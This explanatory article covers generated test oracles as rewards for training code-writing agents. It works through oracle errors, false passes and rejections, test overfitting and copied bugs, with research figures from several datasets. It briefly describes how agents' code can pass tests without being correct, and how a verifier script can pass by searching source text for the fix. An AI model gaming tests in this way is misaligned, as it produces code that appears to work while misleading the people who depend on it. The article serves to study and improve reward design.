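# Automatically generated test oracles as the reward for code-writing agents: oracle errors, test overfitting and specification gaps

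## Tests, oracles and rewards: the background

A code-writing agent is a large language model that can use tools to read files, edit them and run programs. It receives a task in plain language, such as a bug report or a request for a new feature, then writes code, runs it and revises it. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For code, the score usually comes from tests. A script runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and gives a reward if the results match the expected ones.

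A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program behaved correctly on a given input. It can be a list of stored outputs, a second program, a few assertions (lines of code that must evaluate to true) or a checking script. Programmers traditionally wrote oracles by hand. But training requires tests for a very large number of tasks, and developers increasingly use a program or a language model to generate the oracles, with no person checking each one. These generated oracles contain mistakes, which can carry over into the trained agent's behaviour because the oracle's verdict becomes the reward.

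### The parts of a test

*Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, starts with a one-line test asserting that mult(2,3) equals 6. The computer runs the multiplication function on the inputs 2 and 3, then compares the output with 6, and this comparison is the oracle.

Tests of real software have more parts. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models as test writers, divides an executable test into a setup, an input or sequence of actions, and an oracle. The setup might fill a database or supply login credentials. The input might be a number, a web request or a click on a button. The oracle might check for an exact output, a particular error, a relation between several runs of the program, or a safety property. In training, these parts together make up the verifier, the complete executable check that passes or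 fails an agent's code.

### Why the expected output is a problem of its own

A computer can produce random test inputs by the million, but judging the outputs is harder. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that researchers had worked on generating test inputs for nearly four decades, with considerable success, but that none of those advances lets a tester determine whether the output for a generated input is right. Anyone can supply the 6 in the multiplication test, but for a tax calculation or a weather simulation, the tester would have to do the same computation as the program.

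The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. Testing theory at the time largely assumed that the tester had one. Elaine Weyuker challenged this assumption in the early 1980s in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, where she argued that a usable oracle is often impractical to obtain and may not exist. Her clearest cases are programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know.

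Weyuker pointed out that a tester can still often recognise a wrong answer from such a program without knowing the right one. The testing site DevelopSense illustrates her point with the cosine function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 for cos(72) must be wrong. A check like this is a partial oracle because it catches some wrong answers but misses others, such as 0.5.

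Davis and Weyuker proposed a stronger substitute, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second program written independently to do the same job, for instance by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program has a fault, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. If they agree, the tester gains some confidence in the result, but only to the extent that the two programs are unlikely to share a mistake.

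Researchers have long disputed how far that condition holds. Designers of fault-tolerant systems use a related scheme in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the output. Knight and Leveson found experimentally that independently developed versions still tend to fail on the same inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) applies this finding to coding agents. If an agent misreads a specification and writes both the program and its tests from that misreading, the program and tests will agree with each other but both be wrong.

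Sion and April also measured the benefit of partly separating the verifier from the builder. They planted 46 faults in three software services and compared the tests from the agent that had built each service with those from a verifying agent that started from a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. The fresh verifier caught more of the faults (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), but a few of its expected outcomes were wrong. Using a model from a different provider as the verifier did not improve detection further. Three services are a small sample for ruling out a benefit from model diversity, but the result suggests that a good part of the gain comes from not having seen the builder's work.

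The reference programs used in agent training derive from the pseudo-oracle. A tester who uses a pseudo-oracle investigates each disagreement because either program could be wrong, whereas a training system treats the reference program, or reference solution, as correct by definition, so the agent's code is marked wrong whenever the two disagree.

By the time of Barr and colleagues' survey the problem had a substantial literature. They collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the judgement comes from:

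- 317 on specified oracles, which check a program against a formal description of what it should do;
- 245 on derived oracles, which get the expected behaviour from something already at hand, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a pseudo-oracle;
- 76 on implicit oracles, which look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash;
- 56 on what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge.

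A program can match the expected output and still be faulty, or fail a test while behaving correctly. Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, gives examples of both from his colleague Doug Hoffman in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 matches the expected output, but if it takes ten hours, something is clearly broken. A test that expects a network printer to print a page within a minute may fail because someone else's long document was ahead in the queue, even though the printer is working as it should. Hoffman argues that nobody can write down the complete state of a computer before and after a test, including its memory, its disk and every attached device. Each oracle therefore checks some consequences and ignores the rest. Kaner therefore calls oracles heuristics, because they are useful for reaching a decision but sometimes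 wrong.

### From a test result to a reward

A human tester can investigate a strange verdict, but reinforcement learning removes that step. In its basic form, training on code works as follows.

1. The training system gives the agent a task, and the agent makes several complete attempts at it, say eight. Each attempt is a rollout. The attempts differ because the model chooses its output partly at random.
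2. The verifier runs the tests on the code from each rollout.
3. Each rollout receives a reward. In the simplest scheme this is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training procedure changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices made in the better-rewarded rollouts become likelier and the choices made in the others become less likely.

The system then repeats this with the next task, many thousands of times. Step 4 often compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.375. The passing rollouts are then 0.625 above average, so training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones, while the failing rollouts are 0.375 below average, so training makes similar ones less likely.

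The task description appears only in step 1. From step 2 onwards the tests replace it, and nothing in the loop checks them against it. Sion and April describe a closely related situation, in which an agent keeps revising its code during a single job until the visible tests pass. They argue that the tests then act as a reward, and that far more programs pass them than meet the specification, because the tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Their argument is about an agent at work rather than model training, but it applies directly to training because the update in step 4 favours whatever code passed. Test overfitting occurs when code satisfies the tests that produced or selected it but not the task those tests represent.

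### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Code is either correct or wrong with respect to the task, and it either passes or fails. That makes four cases.

| | The tests pass | The tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is correct** | Correct verdict, deserved reward | **False rejection**: good code earns nothing |
| **The code is wrong** | **False pass**: bad code earns the reward | Correct verdict, no reward |

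Barr and colleagues define the two errors formally by comparing a real oracle D with the ground truth G, a perfect oracle that is always right but is unavailable except in trivial cases. D is *sound* if G accepts everything D accepts, or D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any observed behaviour a, which means D produces no false passes. D is *complete* if D accepts everything G accepts, or G(a) ⇒ D(a), which means D produces no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An oracle that fails every program is sound and one that passes every program is complete, but an agent could learn nothing from either because every rollout would get the same reward. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, an oracle cannot have both properties.

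In the original papers, "false positive" has opposite meanings in reinforcement learning and software testing. In reinforcement learning a "positive" is a reward, so a false positive is wrong code that passes, while in software testing a "positive" is typically a reported fault, so a false positive is correct code that fails. The meaning of "false negative" is reversed in the same way. Kaner uses the clearer terms "miss" for a false pass and "false alarm" for a false rejection.

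### An example: sorting customers by signup date

Suppose a training task reads "return customer records sorted by signup date". The dates are text in month/day/year form, so 9/2/2025 means September 2. A language model has written a reference program, and the verifier passes an agent's code only if its output matches the reference program's on every test. This generated oracle has three faults.

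| Fault | Records in the test, in input order | Output the oracle accepts | Output the task allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares dates as text | Ana 9/2/2025, Ben 10/1/2025 | Ben, Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Insists on input order for ties | Chloe 9/5/2025, Dev 9/5/2025 | Chloe, Dev | Either order |
| Never tries a missing date | No such test | Anything | Every record returned, including those without a date |

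The reference program compares dates as text, one character at a time from the left. The character "1" sorts before "9", so the program puts 10/1/2025 ahead of 9/2/2025. This is an oracle error, an expected outcome that contradicts what the task asks for. The test then fails code that sorts by the calendar and passes code that repeats the mistake. Tests that only use dates from a single week in early September, such as 9/2/2025 and 9/5/2025, would not reveal the error, because text order and calendar order agree for those dates.

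The order of Chloe and Dev is a different sort of fault, since the expected output is correct. Both customers signed up on the same day, and the reference program happens to leave tied records in input order. This is incidental behaviour, something the reference program does that the task does not require, and the test turns it into a requirement. The result is a false rejection for any correct program that puts Dev first. How often that happens depends on the agent's tools. Python's built-in sort keeps ties in input order, so most Python solutions would pass without anyone noticing the hidden rule. A database query that sorts by date alone does not guarantee the order of ties.

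The missing date produces a false pass. A program that crashes on a customer with no signup date, or silently drops that customer, does not return the customer records, but it gets full marks because no test includes such a customer. Running more of the program's code during testing does not fix an omission like this. Liang and colleagues also illustrate this with a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorted result can execute every line of the function and still miss a change to the original list. If the expected behaviour came from an implementation that itself alters the original list, the test may even require the violation.

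The tie and the missing date are both specification gaps, differences between what the task asks for and what the tests check. The tests check too much in the case of ties and too little in the case of the missing date. The request also doesn't say where in the order a customer without a date belongs, and no oracle can settle that by itself. A fair test could require that customer to appear somewhere in the output, but not to come last.

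In one rollout on this task, the agent writes code that converts the text to real dates, sorts them by the calendar and handles blanks sensibly, but it fails on Ana and Ben and earns 0. In another, the code compares the dates as text, leaves ties in input order and crashes on the first blank, but it passes every test and earns 1. Training then makes the choices behind the second version more likely the next time a task involves dates.

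## Where the expected outcomes come from

In the customer-sorting example, a language model wrote the reference program, and nobody checked how it had read the dates. Developers also take expected outcomes from solutions accepted in programming contests, programs that people have used for years, and tests that came with a bug fix. Each of the seven main methods validates something different and depends on an assumption that its validation can't confirm.

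### Running a program that already works

The most direct way to get an expected output is to run a correct program and record what it prints. Programming competitions suit this well. Sites such as Codeforces judge each submitted program on their own tests, and the programs that pass are often public, though the tests mostly are not. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used these accepted programs to build a substitute for the missing tests, producing HardTests, a dataset that covers 26,600 problems.

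The test inputs come from the language model GPT-4o, mostly by way of small generator programs that it writes. A language model has trouble typing out a large valid input but can often write code that produces one. There are four kinds of input:

- **Direct:** the model writes ten small inputs modelled on the samples in the problem statement.
- **Random:** the model writes a generator that respects the stated ranges and constraints, and the pipeline runs it twenty times.
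- **By type of answer:** on a yes/no problem, random inputs might nearly all have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would pass. For these problems the model writes one generator per possible answer, which replaces the random generator.
- **Adversarial:** the model describes several flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly.

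One AtCoder problem shows why the adversarial inputs matter. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never climbs, along a row of squares with different heights. A slow program tries every starting square in turn. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the slow program finishes in time and passes. But on 100,000 steadily falling heights, every walk continues to the end of the row, so the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

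GPT-4o also writes a validator function that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement, and the pipeline drops the inputs that fail. The pipeline then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of these inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected outputs.

Correct outputs for the same problem can differ as text, for instance when the items can be in any order. For the 25.4% of the problems where a plain text comparison would therefore be wrong, GPT-4o also writes a comparison function. One problem asks for T divided by X to within 0.001. The tests in TACO, an older dataset, compare the output as text and fail a correct program that prints a different number of decimals. The HardTests comparison function accepts that program's output.

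This costs an average of $0.23 per problem in model fees. It works for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems that have usable solutions. For 6.62% of them, every supposedly correct solution was wrong. The agreement check eliminated all the outputs for another 5.85%, and 3.72% had no valid inputs.

The method assumes that the human solutions are correct, usually because they passed an existing set of tests. He et al. rate accepted AtCoder submissions as highly reliable, but give only a medium rating to programs that passed TACO's tests, because those tests let some wrong code through. Requiring two programs to agree helps, but less than it would if people made mistakes independently, and Knight and Leveson found that they don't. Even a correct solution provides expected outputs only for the inputs someone chose, so the tests can miss bugs that those inputs don't trigger. Even with these limits, the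 HardTests tests catch considerably more wrong programs than the tests in TACO and another older dataset.

Most software doesn't come from a contest, but any finished program can provide expected outputs in the same way. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. ProgramBench is a benchmark, but Yang and colleagues note that the same pipeline could produce training data.

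ProgramBench's hidden tests come from fuzzing, which usually means feeding a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. In ProgramBench, an agent chooses the inputs. It reads the source code, documentation and any existing tests, runs the program with different options and files, and turns what it observes into assertions about printed text, exit codes or newly created files. It also measures which lines of source code the tests execute and writes more tests to reach the others.

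A linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, then flags assertions that check very little, such as only whether the program exited normally, and the agent revises them. A dummy program passed 3.7% of the generated tests on average with the linter, compared with 18.5% without it. Yang and colleagues also discard any test that the original program does not pass every time or that a dummy program passes. The final suites contain 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, they executed 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues limited spending to $9 per program, with up to $3 for each of three agent runs: compiling the program, writing the tests and stripping out the source.

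The assumption is that whatever the original program does is correct. In ProgramBench that is true by definition, because the task is to copy the program, bugs included. It would not be true if someone used the same recorded outputs to judge a task written in plain language, because every bug in the program would become a requirement. Agents in ProgramBench can also run the original as often as they like, which makes it fair to test behaviour that the documentation leaves out. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates. Its README shows a few typical commands, but no README could list every error message and output format in the tool's large library of functions.

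*SpecFirst* also sets out what a perfect score means. Let B be the original program and B̂ the agent's copy. Each test i consists of command-line arguments aᵢ, an input text sᵢ and the recorded output B(aᵢ, sᵢ). With N tests, the score is

(1/N) × Σ 1[B̂(aᵢ, sᵢ) = B(aᵢ, sᵢ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. A score of 1 means that the programs agree on those N inputs. Every truly equivalent copy gets a score of 1, but so does any copy whose differences lie outside the tests. The share of copies with a perfect score is therefore an upper bound on the share that are equivalent. Yang and colleagues call their evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness, which sounds like the opposite but makes the same point: passing is a minimum standard, so a copy that fails is definitely wrong while one that passes may still differ somewhere. The gap can be very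 large. A program that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and 770 tests would cover one in 5.6 million of them.

### Letting language models supply the answers

If there is no trusted program to run, a language model can write the expected outputs directly. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from 124,006 coding questions in existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, rewrote each question in a stricter format and "imagined" around 20 tests for it, each with an input and an expected output. The model predicted these outputs without running a program to compute them.

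Many of the imagined tests were wrong. To filter them out, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a solution to each question, then deleted every test that this solution failed. They also dropped any question with fewer than five remaining tests, since it might be too ambiguous. Filtering reduced the number of tests from roughly 2.3 million to 1.39 million and left 89,422 questions.

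The filter now depends on the stronger model's solution, which nobody checked either. If that solution mishandles empty lists, the filter deletes a correct test with an empty list and keeps a wrong one if the smaller model happened to make the same mistake. Agreement between the two models is good evidence that an expected outcome is correct for easy questions, but weaker evidence for hard ones. The filter is also most likely to delete tests that the stronger model fails, including difficult cases that would have caught errors in other programs.

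He et al. tried an alternative for problems without human solutions. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a slow program that tries every possibility, because such a program is much easier to get right than a fast one. The slow program computes the expected outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. An eleventh input is as large as the problem allows, and the program being tested only has to produce some output for it within the time limit. In one example, a card game, a wildcard can stand for any of seven letters. Trying every combination takes too long for long rows of cards but is manageable for rows of up to ten, and the slow program's outputs on those rows were all correct.

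They compared this with AceCoder's method, using Claude to write the tests in both cases, on 165 AtCoder problems with 50 candidate solutions each. Of the wrong programs, 32.49% passed the AceCoder tests and 17.67% passed the new ones. Only 2 to 3% of the correct programs failed under either method. This suggests that few wrong expected outputs got through AceCoder's filter on these problems, and that its larger weakness was the choice of inputs. For one problem about cafeteria menus, which allows up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, none of AceCoder's sixteen surviving tests had more than five, so slow programs passed. However, the comparison favours the new method, because competition problems have strict time limits and most of AceCoder's own questions do not depend on speed.

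An older approach relies on agreement alone, without the stronger model. In *CodeT* (2023), Bei Chen and colleagues had a language model write many candidate programs for a task and, separately, many tests. They ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. They scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests those programs passed, then returned a program from the highest-scoring group.

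Suppose 12 programs all pass the same 30 tests, while another 20 programs all pass the same 9. The first group scores 360 (12 × 30) and the second 180 (20 × 9), so CodeT picks a program from the first. The reasoning is that correct programs behave alike, whereas wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. This fails when many programs share a mistake. If most of the model's programs compare dates as text, and most of its tests expect text order, the faulty group gets the highest score. CodeT chose among finished programs and involved no training. HardTests uses the same principle in its agreement check, where it is more reliable because different people wrote the programs.

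### Taking tests from a merged fix

Real software projects contain tests that people wrote. A developer who fixes a bug in an open-source project usually submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and merge. A good pull request also adds tests for the new behaviour. The bug report can then serve as the task, the merged change to the program as the reference solution (the gold patch) and the added tests as the oracle. The benchmark SWE-bench established this method with issues from Python projects.

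Scaling up was difficult because every project needs its own libraries, compilers and settings before its tests will run. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 runnable tasks from 11 Python projects, along with 64,689 issues that had no working environment. *SWE-Universe* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used an agent to build the environments. It started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, kept about a million, and produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects.

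1. A language model splits the changes into a test patch, which contains the new or altered tests, and a fix patch, which contains the repair. Pull requests without tests drop out.
2. The agent applies the test patch to the old version of the project, installs what the project needs and writes a script that runs the relevant tests and reports pass or fail.
3. The script runs on the project without the fix, where it has to fail.
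4. The script runs again with the fix in place, where it has to pass.
5. If either result is wrong, the agent revises the script and tries again, for up to 100 turns.

Steps 3 and 4 are the fail-before, pass-after rule, which eliminates scripts that always pass, scripts that always fail and environments where nothing works. On held-out pull requests, letting the agent retry in this way raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

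A script can satisfy the fail-before, pass-after rule without running the program, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect each script and reject those that don't execute the code. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 272 scripts that satisfied the rule, and the inspection rejected 23 of them, leaving 249. Qwen's own, cheaper builder model wrote 264, and the inspection rejected 13, leaving 251.

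This approach assumes that the bug report describes what the tests check. The rule that new tests must fail before the fix and pass after it does little to ensure this, because it only compares two versions of the program and does not take the report into account. For example, a pull request may fix the reported bug and also rename a function. Tests that use the new name satisfy the rule, but an agent that saw only the bug report could not have known the name. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, makes the general point that such tasks come from discussions, habits and expectations among a project's maintainers, and that the extracted report preserves only part of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their task descriptions are ambiguous and some of their tests do not match the description. The mismatch may be different for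 the 90,571 tasks that had no linked bug report, because their descriptions are the pull request's own title and summary, which developers write about a particular solution rather than about the problem.

### Generating the task and its tests together

Developers who build tasks from pull requests are limited to work that somebody has already done. To get new tasks at a chosen difficulty, they can have a language model generate the whole task. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. Each existing task, or seed, has five parts: the instruction, the data files, a reference solution, the tests and the software environment.

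The system first decides how to change the seed. It estimates the current agent's pass rate from its rewards on that seed and predicts the pass rate after each of six rewrites. A rewrite can make the task harder, easier or different at about the same difficulty, and it can deepen or broaden the original task. For a deepening rewrite, "harder" subtracts 0.25 from the estimate and "easier" adds 0.25. For a broadening rewrite, the shift is 65% as large. The system favors the rewrite with the predicted pass rate closest to 0.5, since the agent learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. A seed with a pass rate of 0.9 would therefore get a harder, deeper version, with a predicted rate of 0.65.

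These estimates come from the seed's own tests, so oracle faults can distort them. If those tests reject correct code, the seed looks harder than it is, and the system may make the task easier even though the fault is in the tests.

A language model then rewrites all five parts at once. The prompt forbids changing the instruction alone or adding test requirements that the instruction doesn't mention. After checks on format, file paths and overlap with other tasks, the system builds the environment and runs the generated solution against the generated tests. The task enters the training set only if the solution passes. Four versions of the process, with different rules for choosing the rewrite, each produced 194 to 210 candidate tasks to obtain 100 accepted ones. Each version used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 23,000 to 29,000 per accepted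 task.

A passing solution shows that the task can be completed and that the solution and tests agree, but not that either follows the instruction. A model that reads the customers' signup dates as text would write both the solution and the tests that way. This is the shared misreading that Sion and April described, and it is more serious here because there is no merged fix, human solution or older program to check them against.

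The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. After training on the 100 tasks, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of terminal tasks and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. So the generated tests must be right often enough to be useful, but we can't tell from these gains how many are wrong, since training can improve a model even when some rewards are mistaken.

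### Having an agent write the whole verifier

In SWE-Universe, the agent usually writes a script that runs the project's existing tests. When there is no simple way to run those tests, the agent may write its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe one such case, a bug in the Python library glyphsLib. The agent created stand-in objects, called the faulty part of the library and checked that it ran without raising an error. The script counted as valid because it satisfied the fail-before, pass-after rule and executed the code. But a patch that stopped the error and returned a wrong result could also pass this check.

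An agent that writes a verifier makes more decisions than one that writes only an expected output. It chooses the inputs, how to run the program, what to look at and what counts as a match. A merged fix gives the agent at least one program that the verifier has to pass and one that it has to fail. For larger tasks, such as building an application from a written specification, there may be no such pair. For these cases, *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluating agent that inspects the finished code and assesses it against the specification over several rounds. For web pages, the Qwen Team uses an agent that clicks and types in a live browser as a user would and scores the result against a list of criteria.

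These evaluators can check parts of a request that fixed tests miss, such as whether a page looks right. But their verdicts depend on the evaluating agent's reading of the task, which can be mistaken. Sion and April's fresh verifier, for example, got a few expected outcomes wrong. The Qwen Team, which calls its evaluator approximate, used it to select training data and got better results than with a random sample of the same size. That is a modest standard, since a selector only has to be right more often than chance to meet it.

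### The seven methods compared

The costs in the table are not directly comparable, because the published figures count different things.

| Method | Source of truth | Cost | Most prone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted solutions on generated inputs, as in HardTests | Human programs that passed a contest's tests | About $0.23 per problem, plus existing solutions | False passes when the inputs miss a special case |
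| Recorded behaviour, as in ProgramBench | An existing program | Up to $9 per program | False passes on untested inputs; bugs as requirements if the task is anything other than copying |
| Model-written tests with a filter, as in AceCoder | Agreement between a model's answers and a stronger model's program | About 20 written tests and one solution per question | False passes from small, easy tests; oracle errors that both models share |
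| Agreement among samples, as in CodeT | The most common behaviour | Many programs and tests per task, all run against each other | Oracle errors when a mistake is popular |
| Tests from merged pull requests, as in SWE-Universe | The maintainers' fix and tests | One agent job per pull request, up to 100 turns | Specification gaps, especially details of the fix that the bug report never mentions |
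| Task, solution and tests together, as in Envs-FORGE | One model's reading of the task | Roughly 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per accepted task | Oracle errors that the solution and tests share |
| Agent-written verifier | The agent's reading of the task, sometimes with a known fix as a check | One agent run per task, or one per attempt if the agent judges directly | False passes from narrow checks; misread requirements |

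## Wrong expected outcomes

Oracle errors, such as the expected output in the customer example that put October 1 ahead of September 2, have three main causes. The model that writes the expected output can misread the task or miscalculate. It can copy a bug from the code it was shown. Or the expected output can be right, but the script that compares it with the agent's output is faulty. The cause matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, running a program to get the expected output avoids arithmetic mistakes but copies any bugs the program has.

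### Misread tasks and miscalculated outputs

A model that writes an expected output from a task description has to understand the rule and then apply it to a particular input. For example, if the task is to count the working days between two dates, a model that wrongly includes the first day will be off by one in nearly every test. If the model understands the rule but miscounts, only a few tests will be wrong, mostly those with dates far apart.

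In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write complete tests, then checked by hand what caused each wrong one. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the expected output was at fault in 89% of the wrong tests and the input in the other 11%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder contest problems, the split was 80% to 20%.

In the main experiment they fixed 20 inputs per problem, asked several models for the matching outputs and checked the answers against the benchmark's own solution. With a plain request, GPT-4.1-mini got about 80% of the outputs right on HumanEval but only 45.5% on LiveCodeBench. Nexus, the system they built to improve on this, has three stages:

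1. Four copies of the model criticise a draft set of outputs. One compares them with the wording of the description, one looks at edge cases such as empty lists, one checks general properties (a sorted list must contain the same items as the original), and one works through a likely algorithm step by step. Another copy combines their comments.
2. The model writes a candidate program from the description, and the system checks the outputs against it.
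3. Where an output disagrees with the program, the model sees the error message and revises the output, for up to five rounds.

This raised GPT-4.1-mini to 93.7% on HumanEval and 56.71% on LiveCodeBench, though the abstract gives the LiveCodeBench score as 57.73%. The abstract compares that score with the 46.30% achieved by CANDOR, a rival system whose agents discuss the outputs but never run code. CANDOR's discussion gained less than one point over a plain request on LiveCodeBench.

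Huang and colleagues also tested parts of Nexus separately. On LiveCodeBench, the four critics alone left accuracy at 45.4%, while running a program and revising the outputs raised it to 54.1%. On HumanEval, the critics alone reached 91.7%, compared with 85.2% for running and revising. This is possibly because contest problems need long calculations, which models do badly without running code, whereas the short exercises mostly need careful reading. But the same model also writes the candidate program, and if that program is wrong, the revision stage can turn a correct output into an incorrect one.

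GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models will probably get more of these outputs right.

### Bugs copied from the code

Models often have an implementation in view when they write tests, because it shows them the names, types and setup that a working test needs. It also shows them an answer. Suppose the reference program in the customer example sorts dates as text, and a model has to write tests for it:

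1. The model reads the code and chooses an input, Ana on 9/2/2025 and Ben on 10/1/2025.
2. To fill in the expected output, it works out what the code in front of it would return, which is Ben, then Ana.
3. The system runs the test on the same code. The test passes, so the system keeps it.
4. An agent later submits a program that sorts by the calendar. It returns Ana, then Ben, and fails.

The model has predicted what the code does instead of what it should do. Step 3 reinforces the error. If the model had followed the task and written "Ana, Ben", the test would have failed on the reference program, and the system would probably have "repaired" or deleted the test.

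Older test generators such as EvoSuite deliberately record current behaviour, because their tests are for regression testing, which warns developers when a later change alters something that used to work. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined whether language models are better at capturing the intended behaviour. They gave four models code and a test from 24 Java projects and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. In the key comparison, the assertion was always correct, and the code was either the original or a version with a small planted bug. Given the whole class, GPT-4o-mini classified the assertion as correct 60.3% of the time when the code was correct and 46.6% when it was buggy. In one case, the model's explanation was that the method "is expected to return -2", a value taken from the code, when the correct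 answer was the largest integer that Java can store.

In a later revision of the paper, Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering. It accepted 92.5% of the correct assertions next to correct code but only 65.4% next to buggy code. The newer model was far more accurate overall, but its acceptance rate fell by 27 points when the code was buggy, compared with 14 for GPT-4o-mini. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs or having it summarise the method first did not change the pattern.

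Clues to the programmer's intention did help. One such clue is a test name that describes the expected behavior, such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath". Replacing the names of tests and variables with generic ones lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15.4 points.

The same study measured how often a single generated assertion is right. When the models were given the whole class, 77.0% of GPT-4o-mini's assertions and 75.9% of DeepSeek V3's compiled and passed. The code was correct in this part of the experiment, so an assertion that only described what the code did counted as right. These figures are therefore optimistic for code that may contain bugs. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five assertions per test, at least one passed in about 97% of cases, but identifying the right one requires a program that already works.

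Adding the task description doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), models given a description together with incorrect code wrote tests that caught 38.1% of a set of bugs, averaged over three benchmarks. Tests written from the same descriptions with correct code caught more. A description can also contain the bug. Liang and colleagues point out that documentation generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the model that writes the tests is given only the documentation.

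*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) used 36 real bugs from Java projects rather than planted ones. Each bug came with a test that exposed it. The study deleted the assertions from these tests and had GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, both old models, write new ones. An attempt succeeded if the test failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code. The success rate was about 40% when the models saw only the rest of the test, about the same when they also saw the buggy method, and 53.6% when they saw the whole buggy class.

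Much of the apparent gain from showing the models buggy code came from more assertions compiling. Only 49% compiled when the models saw no code, compared with 76% when they saw the whole class. Among the assertions that compiled, about 82% succeeded when the models saw no code and about 70% when they saw the method or class. The comparison is rough, since the tests that compile without context may be the easier ones. Still, it fits the other results. Seeing the code makes a test more likely to run but may make its expected outcome less reliable.

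The order of work matters too, because an agent that writes tests after a faulty program still has that program in its context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models wrote ten solutions to each of many small Python tasks, and the researchers kept the faulty solution to each task that was hardest to detect. Tests written before the code caught 25% of these faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers excluded easy faults.

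Tests written before the code still missed three quarters of the faults, so writing tests independently of the code is not enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports that test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults, even though the tests included inputs that triggered them and a model derived the expected outcomes from explicit written specifications.

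### Copied bugs in real projects

These experiments mostly used single functions or classes. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) looked for the same effect in 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They made small changes to the code, such as swapping "less than" for "greater than", and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.

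The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code, which gives four possible results.

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
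| Fails | Fails | Rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed the check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests likewise required the code to raise an error. Excluding those, fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1.

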